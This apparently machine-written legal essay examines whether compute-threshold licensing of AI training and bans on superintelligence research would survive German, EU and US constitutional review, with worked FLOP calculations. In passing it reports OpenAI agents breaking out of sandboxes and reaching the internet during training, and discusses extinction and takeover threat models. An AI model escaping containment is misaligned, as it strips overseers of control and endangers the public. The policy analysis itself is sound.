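Suppose the Bundestag requires a license for any training run above 10^26 operations, a figure that has emerged as a standard for extra scrutiny, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Training takes six operations per weight and token, roughly two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections.

A university group plans a model with 7 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens:

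6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 operations

A company plans one with 1 trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the university needs 64 chips for about 38 days and the company needs 100,000 chips for about 35 days. Only the company needs a license, because its run is 20% above the limit, while the university's run is about 1/1,200 of the limit.

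The high threshold is the best argument that the license is necessary and proportionate, because it spares nearly all academic research. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year. A lower threshold would be much harder to defend. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements, four of which name thresholds. One of them would start licensing or monitoring at 10^22, so the university would need permission. A court would then ask why a limit thousands of times higher would not protect the public just as well, and the government would need evidence that models of this size are dangerous. Two of the four proposals would license or monitor the company's run, and the other two, including the one that starts at 10^22, would forbid it.

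The company could also complain of unequal treatment under Article 3(1) of the Basic Law, since a competitor that stops at 9.9 × 10^25 gets almost the same model without a license. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) acknowledges that most risks rise continuously while thresholds are sharp cutoffs. In the genetic engineering case, the Constitutional Court asked only whether the special liability rule was arbitrary, because the law distinguished between situations and not between groups of people. A round compute threshold would pass that test. A court might look more closely where freedom of research is affected, but any threshold will treat some nearly identical cases differently.

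Exempting universities by name would be harder to defend. A university that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations would create the same danger as the company. The Court has also allowed parliament to hold researchers to the same strict liability as commercial growers.

A bigger weakness is that developers can evade the limit. The company could stay just below it by cutting its data to 16.6 trillion tokens. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four other methods, collected by Pistillo and Villalobos, for getting frontier abilities from a training run below a threshold. A developer can refine a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, enlarge a trained model, or give a finished model more computation each time it answers, which needs no extra training. Evasion doesn't make the license unsuitable in the legal sense, but the more developers use these methods, the less protection the state can cite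 to justify the restriction.

### How quickly the number ages

Developers need less computation every year to reach the same ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of roughly two to six a year, based on a 2024 study. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a factor of about three and warns that automated AI research could speed this up. At a factor of three, the computation needed to train a model as capable as the company's would fall below the license limit after about two months and to 4 × 10^25 operations after a year.

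The university would take much longer to match the company's model, roughly four to ten years if it never bought another chip, depending on which end of the range is right. It could take even longer, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help large runs more than small ones. The estimates are also uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found yearly gains of 0.1 to 1.6 units on its scale of ability among models trained with similar amounts of computation.

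Meanwhile, the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Over time, a fixed limit therefore exempts increasingly capable models while still requiring licenses for runs that have become routine.

Parliament has to decide which of these problems to fix when it updates the number. If it wants to keep catching models of the same ability, it has to divide the limit by three each year, which brings it to about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. At that rate, the university's modest run would also need a license after about six and a half years. If parliament wants to burden only the few largest developers, it has to multiply the limit by five each year. After three years the limit would be 1.25 × 10^28, more than 3,000 times higher than under the first approach.

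### Who may change the number

The obvious solution is to let an agency adjust the limit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls it important that any limit written into law can change over time, partly because computation in the first phase of training has become less important relative to later training that rewards good results and to computation used while the model answers.

German constitutional law makes it harder to impose reporting duties, safety conditions and licenses on AI training, because parliament must decide essential matters itself. The magazine Forschung & Lehre (2016) traces this requirement to the principles of democracy and the rule of law. In the accreditation case, the statute failed to meet it because it said little more than that accreditation should follow "applicable regulations". Article 80 of the Basic Law also requires any statute that allows the government to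 issue regulations to specify their content, purpose and extent.

Supporters of a flexible limit can cite the Kalkar reactor case, where the Constitutional Court accepted that safety requirements would change with science and technology. But parliament had already decided that reactors needed a permit, and only the required level of safety depended on the state of science. An agency that can change the AI limit decides who needs a permit at all. That decision is much closer to the core of the right, and an agency with unrestricted power to make it could extend licensing to most university laboratories without a vote in the Bundestag.

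A workable statute would state whether the limit should track a system's ability or its size, and set a range, for example from 10^25 to 10^27 training operations. The agency could change the limit within that range after consulting scientists and publishing its reasons. If new evidence showed danger below the range, the agency could order a temporary change that lapsed after six months unless the Bundestag confirmed it. Replacing computation with another criterion, such as test results, should require a new statute, or at least a list of permitted alternatives in the original one.

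EU law similarly reserves essential decisions for the legislature. Under Article 290 TFEU, a law can let the Commission amend its non-essential parts, and the AI Act lets the Commission adjust the 10^25 threshold in this way. But that threshold triggers extra duties, whereas a license limit determines whether a training run may begin. In 2012 the Court of Justice annulled rules on patrolling the EU's sea borders that the Council had adopted alone, partly because they allowed such serious interference with fundamental rights that the EU legislature had to decide on them. If the Commission sharply lowered a license limit, researchers could cite that judgment to challenge the change.

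If a court found too much delegation, the rules might still bind developers for a time. The Constitutional Court left the accreditation rules in force for almost two years so that the legislature could replace them.

### What an applicant should have to prove

Safety conditions are the easiest to defend. An authority can ask how the applicant will protect the weights, isolate the model during tests and stop the run if something goes wrong. It can also require suitable staff. The Constitutional Court considers terms such as "reliability" and "knowledge" precise enough for a statute because German licensing law has long used them. However, "reliability" must not become a test of political opinions.

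Requiring researchers to prove that their work is useful would be suspect, because the Constitutional Court does not want usefulness to steer science. Spiecker genannt Döhmann mentions that the law allows animal experiments only for certain purposes, but those experiments harm the animal, so their benefit has to outweigh the harm. An AI training run may harm nobody. An authority should therefore not reject a well-contained run because its purpose seems trivial.

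Requiring proof that the finished model will be harmless would be worse. Developers cannot know this before training, so no honest applicant could meet the condition and the license requirement would amount to a ban. The law could instead require a staged plan, as EU rules on genetically modified plants do. For example, a company might test its model at 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations and continue training only if the results stayed within limits set in the license.

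Applicants who meet the conditions should be entitled to the license, as they are under the Stem Cell Act. In Kalkar, the Court let the authorities keep some discretion to refuse a reactor license even if the operator had met every condition. However, an energy company has no claim to freedom of research, and a ministry with the same discretion over training runs could block a project because it disliked the topic.

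### When delay becomes a ban

A slow authority can stop research without refusing an application. In 2008 officials in Bremen refused to renew a neuroscientist's permit for experiments on macaques. The scientist won on appeal in December 2012, and the Federal Administrative Court let that judgment stand in early 2014. The victory took more than five years and would have been worth little if interim court orders had not allowed the work to continue in the meantime.

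AI developers have even less time. Mark and Scher, who support licensing, worry that bureaucratic timelines don't match the pace of AI. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a frontier project that waits a year for its license will be a fifth the size of the largest runs when it starts. If a chip costs two dollars an hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for 30 days costs 144 million dollars. For a doctoral student with three years of funding, a year's delay may end the project.

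Under German law, applicants can usually sue if an authority fails without good reason to decide within three months, and a statute can provide that a permit counts as granted once the deadline has passed. Automatic approval suits moderately risky work, but for the largest training runs it would be hard to reconcile with the state's duty to protect life, because an understaffed office could miss the deadline and so let through a project that should have been stopped.

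Parliament could reduce the delay by letting the company start training before it has the license, but requiring it to stop at 10^26 operations if the decision is still pending. With 100,000 chips, this would give the authority 29 days to decide, and it could examine the actual model instead of a plan. But by then the model would have had five-sixths of its training and might already be dangerous, so this option makes sense only with strict rules on isolation and security from the first day.

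### Whether safety research needs an exemption

The constitution probably does not require an exemption for safety research. The strict liability for field trials also covered research on the risks of modified plants, and a model that researchers deliberately make deceptive can be as dangerous as any other.

An exemption would also be easy to abuse. Nearly every frontier developer studies safety during training, so the company could present its 1.2 × 10^26 run as a safety project. A faster procedure with lower fees would help real safety researchers more and leave the containment rules in place.

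Most safety researchers would never reach the limit, provided that the law counts computation sensibly. Suppose a student downloads a model that a company trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and adds 10^20 more to see whether its safeguards survive. The student would need the same license as the company if the law counts the total, but would use only one-millionth of the limit if it counts just the added computation. Counting the total would be hard to justify for this student, but ignoring earlier training would let a company split one large run into several small ones. The law could count only the added computation unless the same developer, or a partner working with it, carried out the earlier training.

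### The case against licensing

Opponents of licensing can accept that advanced AI may be dangerous and still object that a license reverses the constitutional starting point. Scientists may not begin until they have convinced an official, even though nobody has shown that their particular run is dangerous. The amount of computation only roughly indicates a model's ability, which is necessary but not sufficient for harm. The Constitutional Court called prior review of degree programmes a serious interference, even though those programmes could exist without accreditation. A licensing requirement would go further by prohibiting unlicensed training runs.

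The genetic engineering ruling also offers less support than it seems, because field trials release organisms into the open, whereas a training run can be done on isolated computers. Opponents would add that large companies can afford a licensing department and newcomers cannot. Once a ministry can hold up a run worth hundreds of millions of dollars, it can press the company for concessions that no statute requires, such as changes to the model's answers about the government. Reporting duties, security duties and a power to stop a run on specific evidence would avoid most of these problems.

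The warning about political pressure is a good reason for fixed criteria and access to the courts, but these don't help much if a company quietly gives in because it cannot wait. The argument about isolation is weaker now that OpenAI's agents have broken out of their sandboxes during training and testing. The power to stop a training run also protects people only if the authority notices the danger in time, which is doubtful given that the developers took weeks to understand what had happened.

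A German court would probably uphold a license requirement limited to the few largest training runs, with conditions confined to safety and a short deadline. It might well strike down the same requirement if it applied from 10^22 operations. For thresholds in between, the result would depend on how dangerous models of that size had proved to be, which the government would need to show with test results.

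## Moratoria and bans on research towards superintelligence

Some researchers and politicians want to go beyond licensing and stop all work towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. Their proposals differ greatly in what scientists would have to give up. No court in Germany, the EU or the United States appears to have ruled on a ban of this kind.

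### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. All other research could have continued. Later that year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) presented a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

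The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, calls for an open-ended ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that the work will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it, as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). The statement does not specify which research leads to superintelligence, so a court could not apply it as a law.

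The condition of public support would also raise a constitutional problem in Germany. If scientists agreed that the work was safe but most people still disliked it, the state could not justify keeping the ban by pointing to that dislike, because public unease is not a constitutional value.

A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026 would slow AI indirectly by halting the construction of new data centers until Congress passes safety legislation. This would mainly restrict the companies that build and use data centers, though the shortage of computing power would also affect scientists.

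### What the draft treaty would forbid

The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition of states led by the United States and China. Its draft agreement defines superintelligence as AI so capable that "it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody knows when a model would reach that point, so the draft forbids many earlier steps.

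Training runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal, as would using more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and could use only methods on an official list. With approval, a university group could therefore train a model using 8.4 × 10^22 operations, but it could not use the run to try out a new method.

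The draft also restricts some research regardless of how much computation it uses. This includes training methods that bring general AI much closer to superintelligence or drastically reduce the computation it needs, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and advances in designing and making AI chips. An international technical body would decide which of this research to allow under supervision and which to ban. Nobody could fund, supervise, publish or teach the banned research. Research on specific uses, such as diagnosing diseases or finding drugs, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities.

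A doctoral student who invented a far more efficient training algorithm could break these rules using a few university computers, and a professor could break them by giving a lecture. In German terms, this part of the treaty is a ban on knowledge. It also restricts teaching, which Article 5(3) of the Basic Law protects alongside research.

Enforcing the treaty would affect other rights too. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists measures that a halt might need, including tracking the locations of important researchers and monitoring their computers. The draft treaty gives preference to interviews and whistleblowers, and includes an estimate that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research.

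In 2008 the German Constitutional Court ruled that the state may secretly search people's computers only if facts indicate a concrete danger to an exceptionally important interest, such as life. Germany could probably require machine learning researchers to report their projects, but it could not secretly search all their computers, because skill in machine learning does not indicate such a danger.

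### The American bill and AI that builds better AI

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, cites recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as reasons for the bill. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department issues safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting development and obtain approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

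*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison under the bill, but that it has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The bill also bans systems with "precursor" characteristics, which it defines as any that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six of these characteristics and forbids people to develop, possess, fund or use a system that has even one. The six include the ability to automate AI research, hack into computers and deceive people.

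The sponsors have said that current models can automate research and hack computers, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that leading laboratories already have. Under this wording, a team that makes a small model deceptive in order to learn how to detect deception would also possess a banned system. A German court would probably find such a rule disproportionate, because it would stop much work that endangers nobody and helps protect people.

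In November 2026 Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. When asked how it would work, he pointed to the broader bill, which uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it. A narrow version might forbid developers from letting AI systems choose, run and evaluate experiments on their successors without human decisions. A broad version could make it illegal to ask a chatbot to correct an error in training code.

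The narrow version would restrict only a research method, since people could still study how to build better AI, though more slowly. Freedom of research also covers methods, but a German court would accept this restriction more readily than a ban on the whole subject. Researchers could argue that a duty to supervise the AI systems would be a milder restriction. Parliament could reply that supervision achieves little if the systems work faster than people can follow.

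### How certain the catastrophe must be

The constitutional case for a ban is that superintelligence threatens extreme and irreversible harm, that this harm can arise during development, and that no milder measure protects people as well. Supporters must also show that a ban in one country reduces the danger even if other countries continue the research.

Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. They point out that governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, such as those in the nuclear industry.

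The objection is that nobody has measured this 10%. The researchers who gave such figures in surveys were estimating the outcome of AI development worldwide, with no particular time limit, but a court would need to know how much danger comes from the research the law forbids. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully defend their view that developers will fail to make superintelligence safe in time.

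Supporters can reply that German law does not require proof. The genetic engineering decision allowed parliament to act on an unproven risk, and under the particle collider decision, a lower probability is enough when the possible harm is greater. This is a convincing argument for some state action. But the genetic engineering case concerned conditions on research, and the collider complainant wanted the state to protect her. No court has decided how much evidence parliament needs to close a whole field of research, and a cautious court would probably want more than surveys.

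### Dangerous training and harmless ideas

There is better evidence than a year ago that developing a model can itself cause harm, because OpenAI's agents reached the internet while the company was still training the model. Scher and colleagues add that a state must act before a dangerous model exists, because afterwards it would also have to control everyone's use of the model. This is a good argument for restricting the largest training runs.

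It does not directly justify banning ideas. A new algorithm harms nobody until someone trains a model with it. Supporters answer that limits on computation stop working if methods keep improving. The draft treaty would let people keep computers with the power of up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips without monitoring. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster performs 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second. A forbidden run of 10^24 operations would take

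10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) = 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years.

If better methods cut the necessary computation to a third every year, as Scher and colleagues assume, training a model with the same abilities takes 1/81 as much computation after four years. The unmonitored cluster could then train it in nine days. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone made training about seven times more efficient, according to an estimate they cite.

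This is the best argument for restricting research itself, but it works only if a limit on training is already in force. Without one, a ban on better algorithms achieves much less, because companies can use more chips instead. The argument also covers only research that saves a great deal of computation. A study of why models suddenly acquire new skills might help someone find a better method years later, but so might much of mathematics. A ban on such studies would probably fail the last step of the proportionality test.

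### Milder measures and lost benefits

Scher and colleagues reject licensing as a substitute for a halt because regulators do not know how to make superintelligence safe either. A German court would probably agree that a ban is necessary in the legal sense, because isolation, tests and staged licenses all leave some risk that a ban would remove. Lawyers reached the same conclusion about banning virus experiments.

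Barnett and colleagues think that a worldwide halt to the production of new AI chips might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without restrictions on research into algorithms. This alternative would largely spare scientists, but it would heavily burden chip makers and their customers. German courts do not treat a measure as milder if it shifts the burden to other people.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) analyses the case for a treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It finds that Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence is dangerous far more fully than they argue that a treaty is the best remedy and that states must conclude it now. A court would ask about both the remedy and the timing.

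A court would also consider the benefits that a ban could prevent. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs. Casar says that his bill would not pause all AI, and the draft treaty expressly permits drug discovery research. This answers only part of the objection, because a general model that reads studies, plans experiments and interprets the results might help medicine more than a specialised one. Under the Basic Law, the lives that research could save count in favour of allowing it, but this benefit is as uncertain as the catastrophe the ban is meant to prevent.

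The effect on safety research is harder to judge. A halt would give researchers time to understand existing models. But Scher and colleagues expect much harder safety problems to appear only in more capable models. If they are right, researchers limited to existing models cannot observe the problems they most need to solve. Scher and colleagues would answer that people might not survive the first serious mistake with a more capable model, so nobody should learn by trial and error. The disagreement is about whether work on weaker models can prepare people for stronger ones. Nobody knows yet, so a court would probably leave the prediction to parliament at first.

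### A ban that other countries ignore

If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, according to Scher and colleagues. A German ban would achieve less, because companies train few frontier models in Germany and researchers could move to London or Zurich.

This would hardly make the ban legally unsuitable, because a measure only has to help somewhat. In its 2021 climate ruling, the Constitutional Court also refused to let the state excuse inaction by pointing to other countries' emissions. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a similar excuse in 2024, in a case brought by older women in Switzerland.

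The comparison with climate change has a weakness. When Germany closes a coal plant, at least part of the reduction in emissions usually lasts, but a research team can move to London and finish the same model there.

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and German research contributes one-hundredth of that risk. A ban that ended this research would reduce the risk to 9.9%, which would save 84,000 lives on average in a country of 84 million people. If nine-tenths of the work moved abroad, the ban would save only 8,400. If the ban also delayed by two years a treatment that would save 5,000 people a year in Germany, 10,000 people would die as a result. The ban could even increase the risk from AI if the researchers moved to a country with worse safety rules.

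These numbers are invented, and nobody can supply real ones, but they show why a ban can easily pass the suitability test and still fail the final weighing. Germany may also have more effective options. German companies make mirrors and lasers for the machines that produce the most advanced chips, so coordinated limits on those exports could slow frontier AI worldwide more than a ban on research at German universities would.

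### Whether "superintelligence" is definite enough

Under Article 103(2) of the Basic Law, the state may punish an act only if a law made it a crime beforehand. The law must also be clear enough for people to foresee what is punishable.

The sponsors of the American bill changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. The summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone can easily modify to do so. Current models arguably already match people in a broad range of tasks. The version presented on 23 September covered only AI that exceeds human ability, which raises the question of whether it must outperform an average adult or the best expert in every field.

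A definition based on the power to destroy humanity is no easier to apply, since nobody can safely test for that power. German criminal law normally requires intent, which can include knowingly accepting a possible result. Reason notes that the American bill also punishes recklessness. Under either rule, developers who know that a model's abilities are unpredictable could not tell whether they were about to commit a crime.

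A criminal ban that used only the word "superintelligence" to define the offence would probably violate Article 103(2) of Germany's Basic Law, which requires criminal laws to be specific. A ban on any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence almost certainly would. Supporters can point out that criminal codes contain many vague terms, and in 2010 the Constitutional Court upheld the very broad offence of breach of trust. But courts had narrowed that offence over decades, and no such case law exists for superintelligence.

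American courts also strike down criminal laws that are too vague. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected a sentencing rule for crimes with a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to imagine a typical case of the crime instead of examining what the defendant had done. A judge deciding what "could lead to" superintelligence would face similar guesswork. Mark and Scher consider due process problems negligible, but they were assessing an approval system, not a criminal ban.

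Parliament should instead criminalise something people can check, such as training above a fixed number of operations without permission. The draft treaty partly does this by treating any unauthorised training beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. States can agree on such a presumption among themselves, but a German prosecutor would have to prove what the defendant intended if the crime were attempting to build superintelligence.

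Existing German bans use similarly concrete definitions. The Embryo Protection Act applies from the moment two cell nuclei fuse, which a laboratory can observe. The War Weapons Control Act forbids developing nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but its list of weapons excludes items that serve scientific research. A ban on superintelligence could not copy that exception, because it would have to stop the research itself.

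Parliament also could not leave the definition to an agency. In 2016 the Constitutional Court struck down a criminal provision on beef labelling because it let a ministry decide which violations of EU rules were punishable.

### A pause, a permanent ban and a treaty

A two-year pause would be the easiest to defend. It would end automatically unless parliament voted to extend it, so the government would have to show what it had learned in the meantime. The Constitutional Court upheld pandemic curfews in 2021 partly because they had applied for only a little over two months. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause may be needed, perhaps for several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country.

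A short pause could be followed by a sudden jump in the scale of training. If computing power continued to grow fivefold a year and methods became three times as efficient each year, developers could start training runs with 15 × 15 = 225 times as much effective computing power on the day a two-year pause ended. Parliament would therefore need to let training grow again in steps. Temporary measures can also last longer than expected, as the American funding pause for virus experiments did when it took more than three years. The pause in the American bill has no end date, because it would last until a department that does not yet exist had issued its rules. A German court would probably require such a pause to have a deadline.

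Scher and colleagues think even five years might not be enough and want a halt that could last decades, ending once conditions such as a years-long record of solving safety problems are met. A permanent ban would be much harder to justify. It is not necessary in the legal sense, because a ban that ends when developers can show that superintelligence is safe protects people just as well and restricts research less. A permanent ban can also go unreviewed for a long time, as the ban on embryo research has.

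A treaty would greatly strengthen the argument that a ban reduces the danger, because other countries would have to stop too, but it would still be subject to constitutional review in Germany. The Bundestag would have to approve the treaty by statute under Article 59(2) of the Basic Law, and that statute would have to respect freedom of research. The Constitutional Court can review the statute even before ratification, so that Germany does not promise other states something its constitution forbids. But the Court gives the government wide discretion in foreign policy, and a ban that works worldwide would be much easier to justify when the Court finally weighs its benefits against the restriction on research.

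The draft treaty's decision-making process is a further problem. The head of its technical body could immediately change which research is restricted if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, approved it.

In a 2001 case about NATO's new strategy, the Constitutional Court allowed a treaty to develop without a new vote in the Bundestag, as long as it stayed within the programme parliament had approved. This reasoning might cover small adjustments to the list of restricted research. But after the beef ruling, such a change could not automatically create a new crime in Germany.

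If the EU joined the treaty, its terms would rank above EU regulations but below the Charter of Fundamental Rights. A member state or an EU institution could ask the Court of Justice in advance whether the treaty was lawful. In 2017 the Court found that a planned agreement with Canada on airline passenger data violated the Charter, so the EU could not conclude it as drafted. The EU lacks the power to ban non-commercial research and the treaty could not give it that power, so member states would probably have to join as well. In the United States, the treaty could not override constitutional rights, and its ban on publishing research would still be a prior restraint.

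### Whether the state must impose a ban

Some supporters of a ban on research towards superintelligence could argue that the German state is obliged to impose one. Under the collider decision, the state must ensure that an apocalyptic harm is practically excluded if the warning of it is coherent. If no known safeguard can achieve this for superintelligence, only a ban would seem to be enough.

A German ban would not practically exclude the catastrophe either, because most of the research happens elsewhere. The duty to protect life would more plausibly require the government to seek an international agreement, as the climate ruling does for greenhouse gases. Even when a claim based on this duty succeeds, parliament still chooses the means. In December 2021 the Constitutional Court ordered parliament to protect disabled people in case hospitals ran out of intensive care beds, but let it decide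 how.

No court has decided whether the warnings about superintelligence are coherent enough to trigger the strict standard, or whether a state can have a duty to its citizens to ban a field of research. The case for such a duty would be strongest if a company in Germany were about to start a training run that many experts thought could produce a superintelligence. The state might then have to stop that run, but it could do so without forbidding anyone else's research.
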